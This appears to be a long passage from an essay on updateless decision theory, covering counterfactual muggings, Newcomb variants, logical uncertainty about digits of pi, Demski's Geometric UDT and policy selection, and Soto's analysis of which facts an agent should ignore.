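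Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's first credences already settle what is in the opaque box. Suppose the agent starts out certain that the box is empty. An EDT agent values taking only that box at $0 and taking both at $1,000. It takes both, and being able to bind itself doesn't help, because it is never uncertain about the contents. An updateless agent also takes both if it uses its first credences and ordinary conditional probability, but it takes only the opaque box if it uses an ur-prior under which the contents are uncertain.

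Meacham denies that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument applies here, even though EDT agents look predictably poor. In the open-box problem, an EDT agent expects one-boxers to end up richer, yet it takes both boxes once it has seen inside. In this case it never expects one-boxers to do better, so it does nothing that it would earlier have wanted to prevent.

A critic could appeal to objective chances instead. If the predictor's method has a 99.9% chance of success, one-boxers have a higher expected payoff by those chances, whatever the agent believes. Meacham answers that an agent that doesn't know the chances does badly only because of its ignorance. If it does know them, its credences violate the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances, so it is no surprise that the agent does badly.

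The second half of this answer is less convincing if the agent's certainty came from someone who looked in the box. A person who has seen a coin land tails is right to give heads a credence of zero, even though the chance of heads was one half. Now suppose the predictor reads a design at 6 a.m., and the designer then looks in the box and writes the true contents into the agent. The agent's credences are accurate, but the box is still usually empty if the agent is going to take both boxes.

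A designer who settled the rest of the design before 6 a.m. has a reason to prefer an ur-prior, even though the agent itself, judging by its first credences, would never see that reason. With the 99% predictor from earlier, an agent that takes both boxes whatever it starts out knowing can expect $11,000. An agent that treats its built-in knowledge of the contents like any other observation, and leaves the $1,000 behind when the other box is full, can expect about $990,000.

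### Worlds the agent will never visit

An ur-prior covers far more than coins and boxes. An agent that has to learn about its surroundings needs a prior that gives some probability to many kinds of world. The usual example is Solomonoff's prior, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and favours those generated by shorter programs. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that an updateless agent with a prior like this may fail to act on what it learns.

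Suppose an agent starts out thinking it may end up on Earth or in Lizard World, whose inhabitants admire updateful behaviour. The lizards will reward the agent if its policy is to act updatefully everywhere else, which includes refusing to pay Omega on Earth. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to Lizard World and 1/4 each to Earth with heads and Earth with tails. Paying Omega has an expected value of 0.25 × 10,000 − 0.25 × 100 = $2,475, and refusing has an expected value of half the lizards' reward. If the reward is above $4,950, the agent refuses, even after it sees that it is on Earth.

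In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one reader objects that updateful agents have this problem too. An updateful agent might believe that God will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. The reader thinks a reasonable prior would solve the problem in both cases by giving such stories very low probabilities. Demski replies that UDT makes things worse, because an updateless agent has to deal with Lizard World as well as stories like the apple one, while an updateful agent can ignore Lizard World once it knows it isn't there. A low probability also doesn't fully solve the problem. If Lizard World has a probability of one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion is still enough to make the agent refuse, so the prior would have to limit the size of the rewards as well.

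Another reader points out that for every Lizard World there might be an anti-Lizard World that punishes the same behaviour. Demski concedes that he overstated his case, but doubts that everything cancels out. A third reader suggests that limits on computing power keep the problem small. The inhabitants of worlds with resources like ours have little reason to use them to model us, and we can't work out what the inhabitants of much more powerful worlds would want. This may mean that a real agent doesn't need to think about the lizards, but it doesn't show that their wishes would be irrelevant if the agent could work them out.

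Demski's second example has no exotic worlds. Omega comes back every week about the same coin toss. On tails it asks the agent for another $100 each time, and on heads it would have paid the agent another $10,000 each time. Over 100 weeks, the policy of always paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 10,000 = $495,000 under an even prior. After 100 weeks on tails, an agent that follows this policy has lost $10,000 on a coin toss whose result it has known all along, and it will keep paying whenever Omega asks.

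Several readers would happily keep paying. One compares the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and Demski later grants that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition. The readers are right about the arithmetic, because repetition changes both amounts in the same proportion. Still, the example shows a difference from ordinary learning, where an agent's early opinions matter less as evidence comes in. Even if an updateless agent learns everything about its world, its prior still determines how much it will give up there for the sake of other worlds.

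### Learning first and stopping later

Wyeth thinks this is a reason not to build agents that are updateless from creation. He takes the point of view of a designer who wants an agent to do well in the actual world. If the designer knows that the coin landed tails but gives the agent an even prior, the agent will hand over $100 to benefit a world the designer knows isn't real. Wyeth calls this a tax. An agent with a broad prior might make such sacrifices for a vast number of imaginary worlds, leaving everyone in the actual world worse off.

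Wyeth doubts that such agents would do well in competition with others. If one started with a lucky prior and became powerful anyway, he would count that as a failure to build an agent that serves its designers' interests. An EDT agent's credences can move closer to its designers' as it sees what they have seen, whereas an updateless agent keeps choosing by a prior that they may never have shared. He also has a more practical worry about early commitments, which is that an agent that can edit its own code before it understands it will usually just damage itself.

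He therefore wants an agent to keep updating at least until it knows more than its designers. The designers could prevent it from modifying itself until then, give it a prior that makes it cautious about doing so, or have it trust only them to change its code. He notes that humans had to wait, since nobody can rewrite themselves before adulthood.

Wyeth's argument is strongest for facts that the designers already know. Suppose they saw how one coin landed last week, and someone will toss another next week. They expect an agent that pays for last week's coin to lose $100, and an agent that pays for next week's to gain $4,950 on average. An agent that learns what they know and then stops updating will refuse to pay for last week's coin but pay for next week's, as they would want. Learning first is a way to give an agent its designers' prior without writing it all down. But if the agent stops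 updating too early, it will pay for worlds that its designers have ruled out, and if it stops too late, it will turn down bargains they would have wanted it to make.

Defenders of UDT reply that agents themselves want to stop updating, as CDT and EDT agents do when they rewrite themselves to deal with Newcomb's predictor. Designers therefore seem to have little reason to build agents that update, since those agents would replace themselves at the first opportunity.

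Wyeth answers that these agents want to stop updating only from now on. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. has no reason to go back to a prior that lacks what it knew at 7 a.m. This is a good answer for an agent that has had time to learn, but for a new agent "from now on" means from creation. Before looking, a new EDT agent with even credences about last week's coin would bind itself to pay. It would value doing so at $4,950, while its designers, who know that the coin landed tails, would value it at −$100. The agent's wish to stop updating shows only that stopping is good according to its own probabilities, and its designers have better ones. This is also why Wyeth's proposal has to prevent or discourage early rewrites.

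The designers may themselves be in a counterfactual mugging. Suppose that on heads Omega pays them $10,000 only if it predicts that, after seeing tails, they would have built an agent that pays. Wyeth would still build an agent that refuses. He thinks people who made no binding commitments before they learned about their world should be glad, and should not pay because of imaginary ones. Someone who would pay Omega in person has no reason to agree with Wyeth, but would still want the agent to use that person's prior rather than a much broader one.

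The defenders' reply also assumes that an updateless agent would not want to replace itself. In 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results for several versions of UDT. Such results need assumptions that rule out cases like one described by a commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. In that case, a person decides whether to program an AI to take a certain action a thousand years later. The person's decision probably correlates with those of other humans and other evolved species. If the AI decides when the time comes, with vastly more computing power, its choice probably correlates with those of other superintelligences. An agent might therefore not trust its later self to choose, even though both follow UDT. Demski thinks a proof could assume that outcomes depend only on an agent's policy and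 not on how the agent arrives at it. The commenter doubts that this holds in practice.

Demski's own compromise is a lagging prior, in which the agent follows UDT with the credences it had at some earlier date. That date keeps moving forward, so the agent eventually takes every fact into account. If the repeated coin landed tails, an agent with a lag of 52 weeks would pay for a year, losing $5,200, and then stop. It would still pay when Omega tosses a new coin each week, because a year earlier its credences about that coin were even. The drawback is that, before the first toss, the agent would prefer to commit to paying for ever. Demski accepts that deviations from UDT may create such incentives, and he doesn't claim that rationality requires the lag.

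### Bargaining between hypotheses

A designer who wants to give an agent a prior directly has to know what that prior is. In the dialogue that ends *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a defender of UDT proposes that we give an AI exactly our own prior, because a broader one would make it sacrifice our interests to worlds we don't believe in, and a better-informed one would make it miss trades that we endorse. Demski replies that we are not sure what our prior is. Suppose there are two candidates, and the AI could find out which is correct. If it is updateless about this question too, it may choose a policy that does well on average across the two but is catastrophic according to the correct one.

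Demski works out a solution in *Geometric UDT* (2025) for a case where the uncertainty is about values. Suppose designers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and that the AI will find out which within seconds. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The wrong choice is worth nothing. Always making rainbows averages 50, and always making puppies averages 45. Making whatever humans turn out to value averages 95, so an updateless AI acts on what it finds out.

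Demski then gives each hypothesis what he calls "nosy neighbor" values. If humans value puppies, they also value the puppies that the AI would have made in the world where humans value rainbows, and the same goes for rainbows. (Someone who cares about certain patterns in mathematics, wherever they occur, has values of this kind.) The averages are now different:

| Policy | Value if humans value puppies | Value if humans value rainbows | Average |
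|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make whatever humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

The updateless AI now makes rainbows even when it has discovered that humans value puppies.

Under Geometric UDT, the AI treats the two hypotheses like parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, it falls back on the policy that an updateful agent would follow, which here is to make whatever humans value. Otherwise it uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash and chooses the policy π with the largest product of gains over that fallback:

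(value of π if puppies − 90) × (value of π if rainbows − 100).

The AI should consider only policies that leave neither hypothesis worse off because, as a commenter points out, the product of two losses is also positive. In this example, any gain for one hypothesis is a loss for the other, so the AI keeps the fallback. Humans who value puppies get 90, whereas ordinary UDT would have given them nothing.

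A trade becomes possible if rainbows are twice as easy to make in the world where humans value puppies, so that filling that world with them is worth 200 under the rainbow hypothesis. Ordinary UDT then selects always making rainbows, which averages 150. Geometric UDT has the AI make only puppies in the world where humans value rainbows, and one quarter puppies and three quarters rainbows in the other world. This policy is worth 90 + 22.5 = 112.5 under the puppy hypothesis and 150 under the rainbow hypothesis. Both values are higher than under the fallback, and no other policy gives a larger product of gains.

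An ordinary UDT agent would count this policy among its best if its prior gave the puppy hypothesis about 69% instead of 50%. *Geometric UDT* therefore distinguishes an "honest" prior, which represents what the agent believes, from a "fair" prior, which results from the bargaining. The agent uses the honest prior to work out the fallback and the fair prior to judge policies.

One commenter thinks the original updateless AI was right. If humans care equally about both worlds under either hypothesis, it hardly matters which world is real, and the AI may as well make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees that this would be right if humans had a single set of values that was half about puppies and half about rainbows. But if humans have one true set of values and don't know which, he argues, Geometric UDT is better by those values whatever they are. This is true compared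 with the updateful fallback but not compared with ordinary UDT, because humans who really value rainbows get 150 under the bargain and would have got 300 if the AI had made only rainbows. The bargain works like insurance, so someone who cares only about the average outcome has no reason to accept it.

The method also fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. No policy can benefit both, so at least one gain is always zero, which makes the product zero. The AI therefore has no reason to choose a policy that would help all the other hypotheses. Demski expects such opposed pairs to be common if machine learning generates the hypotheses, and suggests bargaining only within a coalition that very probably includes human values.

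The same method can handle uncertainty about the prior, but the results depend on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. Suppose heads and tails are separate hypotheses in the counterfactual mugging, and the fallback is to refuse. If the agent pays, the tails hypothesis loses $100. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* notes that the heads hypothesis has no way to compensate it, so the agent refuses even if its prior gives heads and tails equal weight. If Omega makes a second offer on the same toss with the sides reversed, each hypothesis gains $9,900 from accepting both offers, so the agent accepts. If heads and tails belong to a single hypothesis, the agent averages over them and pays even when there is only one offer. A designer who adopts Geometric UDT still has to decide which facts the agent should bargain over and which it should average over.

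## Facts the agent could calculate but has not

An agent learns by thinking as well as by observing. Someone who works out 17 × 23 in their head learns something new without observing anything. This makes the moment of creation hard to define for an agent with limited computing power. When the agent is switched on, it has calculated nothing and can't choose. If it then compares 1,024 policies and takes a thousand steps to evaluate each, it finishes about a million steps later, and any of those steps may have taught it something that bears on the choice. The agent therefore has a long series of sets of early credences, and an updateless agent must judge its policies by one of those sets.

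*Embedded Agency* contrasts real agents with Alexei, who plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what each sequence of button presses would do in any given game. He has no logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that calculation alone would settle. Textbook decision problems usually assume that the agent, like Alexei, has no logical uncertainty.

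### The mugging with a digit of pi

In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks readers for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Yuan gives each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of about 1/10 and expects readers to do the same, although nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi.

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a digit like this. Omega calculates the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8, and asks the agent for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent would pay for an even one. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit, and considers odd and even equally likely, values the policy of paying at $4,950, the same as with the coin.

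Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow those even odds, because it has a rule that if A entails B, B must be at least as probable as A. The axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi entail that the 10,000th digit is even. An agent that is certain of them must therefore be certain that the digit is even, before it has observed anything. Paying is then worth 0 × 10,000 − 1 × 100 = −$100. Going back to an earlier prior doesn't help, because every prior that obeys the rule gives the same answer.

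One commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) takes this as a sign that the right treatment of logical uncertainty may not be fully Bayesian. Another objects that even odds are consistent with what the agent has worked out so far. The two commenters mean different things by "consistent". Even odds break the rule, but an agent that can't do the calculation can't tell that they do, and it still needs a number to bet with.

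A third commenter sees no reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. If a safe contains the answer to a factual question, and anyone could find the combination by solving a mathematical problem, then being ignorant of the contents feels just like being ignorant of the solution. The opposing view in the same discussion is that an agent learns from observation where it is among the possible worlds, but can learn from calculation that some of those worlds were never possible. On this view, someone who pays over a digit gives up money for a world that could not have been real, unlike someone who pays over a coin.

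### What Omega would have to predict

An agent might try to win whichever way the digit turns out by calculating it and handing over $100 only if it is odd. If the digit is odd and Omega predicts the agent by running its program, the program will calculate an odd digit and hand over the money, so Omega will pay $10,000. If the digit is even, the agent refuses and loses nothing.

Nesov's Omega is harder to fool. It finds the step in the program that calculates whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "even", and sees what the rest of the program does. The cunning program then refuses to pay, so it gets nothing when the digit is odd. Omega does the same with a coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega replaces "heads" with "tails" in the agent's memory and sees whether the agent would pay.

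The replacement is harder to define for a digit than for a coin. A commenter asks whether the agent should also pay if Omega asks about the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how Omega would compute what happens if 0 were odd. The commenter concludes that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a mathematical fact were different, because the answer depends on how Omega's code makes the change. An agent that knew this code would rewrite itself to produce whatever result Omega rewards. Nesov replies that knowledge of a remote digit is fairly easy to locate because it comes from a single procedure, while knowledge that 1 is odd is spread throughout the program.

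Omega could avoid the surgery by telling the agent that the digit is even and watching what it does. The agent's response is then well defined, but an agent that checks the digit will catch Omega lying. Another suggestion under Nesov's post is for the agent to doubt its own check. If its calculation comes out even, either the digit is even or the agent is an altered copy inside Omega's prediction. It can't tell which, so it should act as though it doesn't know the digit, and pay. The same self-locating argument makes a CDT agent take one box when it might be a simulation. Both uses of the argument have the same weakness, which is that Omega may not run anything that resembles the agent.

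A more general proposal, from the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, is that Omega should believe whichever statement about the agent has the shorter proof. Suppose the digit is odd. Then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true in standard logic, because a false statement implies everything. But their proofs may differ in length. A short proof might follow the agent's code from the supposition that the digit is even, while a long one has to calculate the digit first and then use the contradiction. One commenter asks what happens if the digit itself has a very short proof. The reply is that such a digit can no longer serve as a coin flip, because even a CDT agent would have known the result too early to want to commit to paying.

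### Writing a program that will know more

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an agent can't easily refuse to pay. Suppose an AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi and has to write a program that will face Omega on its behalf. The program will have all the computing power it needs, and the AI will receive any winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if Omega asks. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks odd and even are equally likely should accept, so it writes a program that pays.

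The AI would gain nothing by having the program check the digit first. Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so the program can already infer this from the request.

The program will then pay $100 while holding a proof that the digit is even. To the program, this is like paying because 2 + 2 = 4. The post concludes that consistency seems to require a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent gets from its creator and never changes. The author finds this startling, because such an agent might have to accept bargains that benefit copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

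An agent can't keep all its mathematical ignorance, however. Suppose someone offers it $100 for correctly saying whether a digit is odd or even, and no predictor is involved. An agent that still treats the two answers as equally likely can expect $50, while one that calculates the digit gets $100. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which reports on a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a method for building an agent that pays Omega but still calculates the digit for a straight bet. The agent chooses a program to run instead of an action.

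The method starts with two theories of arithmetic. Both contain the usual axioms, but one adds that the billionth digit of pi is even and the other that it is odd. One theory is inconsistent, but the agent doesn't know which. To estimate what a program would achieve, the agent draws proofs at random from each theory, with a probability that depends on their length, and throws out the invalid ones. It then counts how often each amount of utility comes up as the conclusion of a proof that starts from "the agent runs this program". It averages the results over the two theories and runs the program with the highest expected utility.

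An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that paying Omega earns a billion dollars. But such a proof must first use the digit to derive a contradiction, which makes it long, and a method that favours short proofs will rarely select it. In the mugging, a program that pays therefore loses $100 under one theory and gains $10,000 under the other, so the agent runs it. In the straight bet, a program that calculates the digit first wins under both theories. The method works only "given a suitable prior" over theories, so someone still has to decide which mathematical facts the agent should treat as uncertain.

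### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) raises the same difficulty with two agents. One wakes as a paperclip maximiser, which wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that Omega used this digit to decide who would control the universe and what the universe could produce. The agent calculates the digit and confirms that it is odd. A staples maximiser then asks it to hand over control.

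| Digit | Who has control | If that agent keeps control | If it hands control over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Staples maximiser | 10¹⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |
| Odd | Paperclip maximiser | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples |

The staples maximiser argues that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap. At even odds, the paperclip maximiser would have compared

keeping control: ½ × 0 + ½ × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁹ paperclips

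swapping: ½ × 10²⁰ + ½ × 0 = 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips.

Before the paperclip maximiser knows whether the digit is odd or even, swapping control is worth ten billion times as much to it as keeping control. The staples maximiser's figures are the same, with the odd and even cases switched. But once the paperclip maximiser knows the digit is odd, keeping control brings 10¹⁰ paperclips and handing it over brings none.

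If the staples maximiser is right, an agent should honour deals that it would have made in ignorance of mathematics it now knows. Wei Dai asks whether it should also honour deals it would have made before it knew that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. The stakes make this question more pressing, because the swap is worthwhile at any credence in an even digit above about one in ten billion. An agent that went back to a state in which it was only 99.9999999% sure of simple arithmetic could be bound by a deal of this size that depended on the arithmetic being wrong. Wei Dai also asks whether, if the staples maximiser is wrong, the agent should have refused to swap even before it knew the digit. Refusing at that point seems hard to accept, because swapping looked ten billion times better.

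One commenter first defends the refusal on the grounds that both agents can calculate the digit, so both know that the universe with 10²⁰ paperclips is impossible and that the staples maximiser has nothing to offer. The reply is that if Omega had explained the arrangement before the paperclip maximiser could calculate the digit, and had let it rewrite itself, it would have become an agent that hands over control. The commenter then notices that learning the digit makes things worse whatever the digit is. A maximiser that knows Omega has given it control can get at most 10¹⁰ of what it wants, and one that knows it has no control can get nothing, though both could have hoped for 10²⁰ before learning the digit. The commenter ends up unsure of the right decision.

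Several commenters on Wei Dai's post point out that the swap benefits the paperclip maximiser only if the staples maximiser would have handed over control had the digit been even, so the paperclip maximiser needs to know how the other agent makes decisions. Others look for a reason to swap that doesn't rely on impossible worlds. If Omega used a quantum coin to pick which digit to check, the agent might have faced a digit that was even. An agent that expects many such offers, about different digits, also does best by accepting them all. These are good reasons where they apply, but they replace the logical uncertainty with ordinary uncertainty about which digit comes up, so they don't apply if there is only ever one digit and Omega was always going to use it.

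According to another comment, an agent that commits itself to the most general policy it can should do so at the first opportunity, which the programmer has when creating the agent. If the programmer doesn't know the millionth digit of pi, the agent may act as though it doesn't know it either. This gives Wei Dai's regress a natural stopping point, because every programmer knows that 1 + 1 = 2. It also means that the deals an agent honours depend on which mathematical facts its programmer knew.

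In Wei Dai's practical example, two people are building an AI together and want different things from it. They could agree now on how much weight it should give each person's goals, or let it set the weights later, once it knows how efficiently it can serve each goal. Weights agreed now will probably look wrong later, but if they wait, the AI's findings may favour one of them, who would then have less reason to compromise.

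### Choosing a policy early and thinking later

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes a way for a bounded reasoner to handle these cases. The reasoner is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements, and the prices serve as the probabilities. Call its probabilities after n steps Pₙ. An agent with n steps available does the following:

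1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), such as the logarithm of n. With a million steps available and logarithms to base 2, it stops after about 20.
2. It uses these early probabilities to choose a policy, which here is a program that takes the later probabilities Pₙ as input and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor for the full n steps and does what the policy says.

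In symbols, with E standing for the expectation under the early probabilities,

chosen policy: the p that maximises E(U | policy = p)

action: p(Pₙ).

In the mugging with a digit of pi, the agent chooses its policy after f(n) steps of calculation. If the digit is too hard to calculate in that many steps, paying looks better and the agent pays, at least once it has enough computing power for its early probabilities to be sensible. The policy can also specify how to use later knowledge, so for a straight bet on the digit, the agent can choose to bet on whatever the longer calculation shows.

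Demski also applies the method to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out what the predictor concluded, so it knows what is in the opaque box before it chooses. If it acts on this knowledge, it takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that chooses its policy early enough doesn't yet know the contents, and the predictor can repeat the short calculation that selects the policy. The agent therefore picks a policy of taking only the opaque box and finds the million there.

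A third case resembles the Prometheus problem. A creator wants an agent that plants flowers, and runs an agent's code only after checking that the agent will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists, it plants flowers. This method fails if the agent can infer its existence too soon, either because its designer gave it axioms about itself or because it has already received data from its senses. So whether an agent treats its own existence as uncertain may depend on what it starts with and how long it thinks before choosing.

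The method depends on stopping at the right moment. If the agent stops too late, it already knows the digit and refuses to pay. If it stops too early, its probabilities are still close to nonsense, and so is the policy it picks. If the function f grows more slowly, the agent can pay over easier digits but needs more computing power before it behaves sensibly. Demski accepts this as a real trade-off, since an agent that pays over easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. But it bothers him that the method comes with no guidance on choosing f, and he calls it a "dirty trick".

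Stuart Armstrong suggests in the comments that the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and settle its response as soon as it finds one. Demski answers that the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo proposes an extra stage, in which an even earlier reasoner chooses how the early one should choose. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, replies that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but give more control to a very ignorant reasoner. He thinks no general solution is possible. An agent stops too early if it has taken in too little information and too late if it has taken in too much, so to know where to stop, it would have to know already which information it wants to use, or start with a lucky prior.

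In another case, Troll Bridge, Demski expects the method to fail whatever f is. The agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge. But it sometimes tries a random policy to learn, and if it crosses during one of these experiments, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the early reasoner could prove that crossing brings 0, the agent would cross only in experiments, so crossing really would bring 0. The agent can follow this argument. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing brings 0 and never crosses deliberately. Demski says that he hasn't checked the proof in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubts it in the comments.

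Demski also notes that the agent is stuck with the policy it picks early on. Unless that policy allows for reconsideration, more thinking about which policy to follow can't help. More broadly, he concludes that the agent can view its problem from many levels of computing power. Each level gives a different answer about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and none of these answers stands out as correct. If he is right, there may be no fact about what a bounded agent's policy would have been worth "at creation", only what it seemed to be worth after 20 steps or after 2,000.

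Demski later became more doubtful about extending UDT to logical uncertainty. Thinking for longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid, and logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs after a short run. An early choice would be safe only if the early beliefs reflected how unreliable they were, so that the agent knew to leave most decisions until later. Nobody has found probabilities that reliably do this. Demski still thinks it is worth being updateless about observations, but doing the same for calculations no longer seems sensible to him. He is uncomfortable with this position because he doubts that the two can be cleanly separated. One option he considers is to give up on being updateless from a fixed prior and instead build an agent that learns to handle the problems UDT gets right.

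### Deciding which facts to ignore

Soto formalizes the choices between these extremes. He says that an agent updates on a fact if, in some case, it would have acted differently had the fact been different. An updateless commitment specifies which of the facts the agent might learn won't affect what it does.

If S contains three facts, p, q and r, there are 2³ = 8 possible commitments. An agent that ignores none of them is completely updateful, and one that ignores all three is completely updateless. Ignoring only p is more updateful than ignoring both p and q. But ignoring only p and ignoring only q can't be ranked this way, because each agent uses a fact that the other ignores. Agents therefore can't just choose a point on a single scale from updateful to updateless.

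Soto uses "updateless" more strictly than Wei Dai does. In Soto's terms, the UDT agent that drew balls from an urn updates on the draws, because the probabilities it states depend on them. His scheme describes which facts an action may depend on, and UDT is one way of choosing those facts. Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agrees, but says that the agent's past self still had to decide how it should respond to information, and may have decided badly.

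In practice S is infinite, and no agent can list everything it intends to ignore. It has to commit to a finite program that accepts or rejects each fact as it comes up. This limits its options, because there are more subsets of an infinite set than there are programs. The agent also doesn't know all of S, since some facts concern things it has never thought of. It may not know how a given program would treat most of them. At each step it can either think more about some program or commit to one.

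Thinking more can change what the agent later chooses, because "this program accepts fact p" is itself a fact about the world and so belongs to S. By investigating the program, the agent may learn something it would have preferred to ignore. Soto uses this to answer the suggestion that an agent should learn everything and then decide what to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, so does its action. Suppose the agent calculates the digit of pi, sees that it is even, and then considers whether to act as though it didn't know. It has no reason to do so, because acting on the digit saves it $100. If it had decided this before calculating the digit, it would have been choosing from its earlier credences, which is what an updateless agent does anyway.

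Soto therefore sees a permanent trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend more on what it learns can respond better to its situation, but it can gain less from having been predictable. He thinks real agents resemble a version of policy selection in which the part that chooses policies also keeps learning, but more slowly. Such an agent might pay Omega over a particular digit for a long time and then stop, as an agent with Demski's lagging prior would.

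### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One of Soto's readers proposes to avoid most of this by treating calculations differently from observations. When the agent compares policies, it uses a prior over possible worlds and ignores what it has observed, but it uses the result of every calculation it has done. It therefore pays Omega when the outcome depends on a coin flip, but refuses when it depends on a digit of pi that the agent has already calculated.

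| Problem | Updates on everything | Updates on calculations only | Chooses a policy before it knows the digit or the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging with a coin | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Mugging with a digit of pi | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Straight bet on a digit | Calculates it | Calculates it | Calculates it |
| Newcomb's problem with a weaker predictor | Takes both | Takes both | Takes one |

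The reader gives two reasons for the compromise. The first is that it never gives an agent a motive to avoid thinking clearly. This should limit commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before they learn about their rivals. The second is that it lets agents cooperate in the kinds of Newcomb-like problem common in the real world. The reader admits that the agent would do badly if muggings over digits were common, but sees no reason to expect this. If one did come up, the agent could still commit itself in advance, for example by building another agent that pays.

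Soto has two objections. First, he doubts that facts of calculation can be sharply separated from facts of observation. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that we can't cleanly separate statements that are true by meaning or logic from statements that are true because of how the world is. Soto allows that this may not matter in practice if all sufficiently advanced agents would classify facts in the same way. He is more worried that other agents won't accept the compromise. If every agent were sure that the rest had given up the advantages of ignoring calculations, each could safely do the same. But agents may start with very different priors and commit before their views converge. He also doesn't think committing in advance solves the problem, because the agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much about anything.

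The reader doesn't see why the line between observation and calculation is blurred, because a designer can specify a prior over worlds and a channel through which observations arrive, then count everything the agent works out internally as calculation. The reader also asks what realistic situation would make other agents' behaviour a problem, and is willing to lose some value for a simpler theory.

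This gives a program a definite line, but in an odd place. Suppose one agent works out a digit of pi itself, and another reads the same digit from the screen of a reliable calculator. Although they have the same information, the first refuses to pay Omega, while the second pays because it ignores what it has seen and its own calculations still leave the digit open. The second agent also has a reason not to check the calculator's answer by working out the digit itself. Before it knows the digit, remaining an agent that pays is worth $4,950 to it. If it does the calculation, it will refuse whenever Omega asks, and Omega will foresee this and pay it nothing if the digit is odd. The claim that the compromise never discourages clear thinking is therefore too strong, since the agent would give up almost $5,000 to avoid doing arithmetic.

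The weaker predictor in the table is a more ordinary problem for the compromise than Omega is. An agent with a lot of computing power will often deal with people and programs that have less. They may still be able to foresee the agent's policy, even though the agent can work out everything they concluded. An agent that updates on all its calculations will take both boxes from such a predictor and usually get only $1,000. To get the million, it has to settle its policy before it works out what the predictor did.

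## Whether commitments fixed at creation bind later behaviour

Settling a policy early helps an agent only if it still follows that policy later, when it may have learned something that counts against it. An agent that intends to leave $1,000 behind can change its mind once it sees the money. Three different things might hold it to its policy:

- **A lock.** The agent has removed its other options, for example by rewriting its program. It complies because it can't do anything else.
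- **A resolution.** The agent decided earlier what to do, but all its options remain open. It complies only if it has the willpower, or if it treats its earlier decision as a reason.
- **A commitment it never made.** The agent works out what it would have bound itself to do if it had had the chance. It complies only if it now accepts a theory that tells it to.

A newly created agent has not yet committed to anything, so if a policy constrains its first choice at all, the constraint must come from a commitment the agent did not make.

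### Satan's Apple

An agent that cannot bind its later choices can lose a great deal, even if it reasons well at every step. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may take any finite number, but must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many.

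Meacham adds numbers. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, and each piece is worth its size to Eve. Leaving the Garden costs her 10. Satan makes the second offer 30 seconds after the first, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he gets through all of them in a minute. Eve's results are

taking no pieces: 0

taking the first k pieces: 1 − 1/2ᵏ

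taking every piece: 1 − 10 = −9.

Suppose Eve believes that her choice about one piece has no bearing on her choices about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, refusing the first piece won't save her. If she is going to take only finitely many, taking the first piece is safe. Either way, taking it gains her 1/2, so she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she ends up with −9, and she could foresee this from the start.

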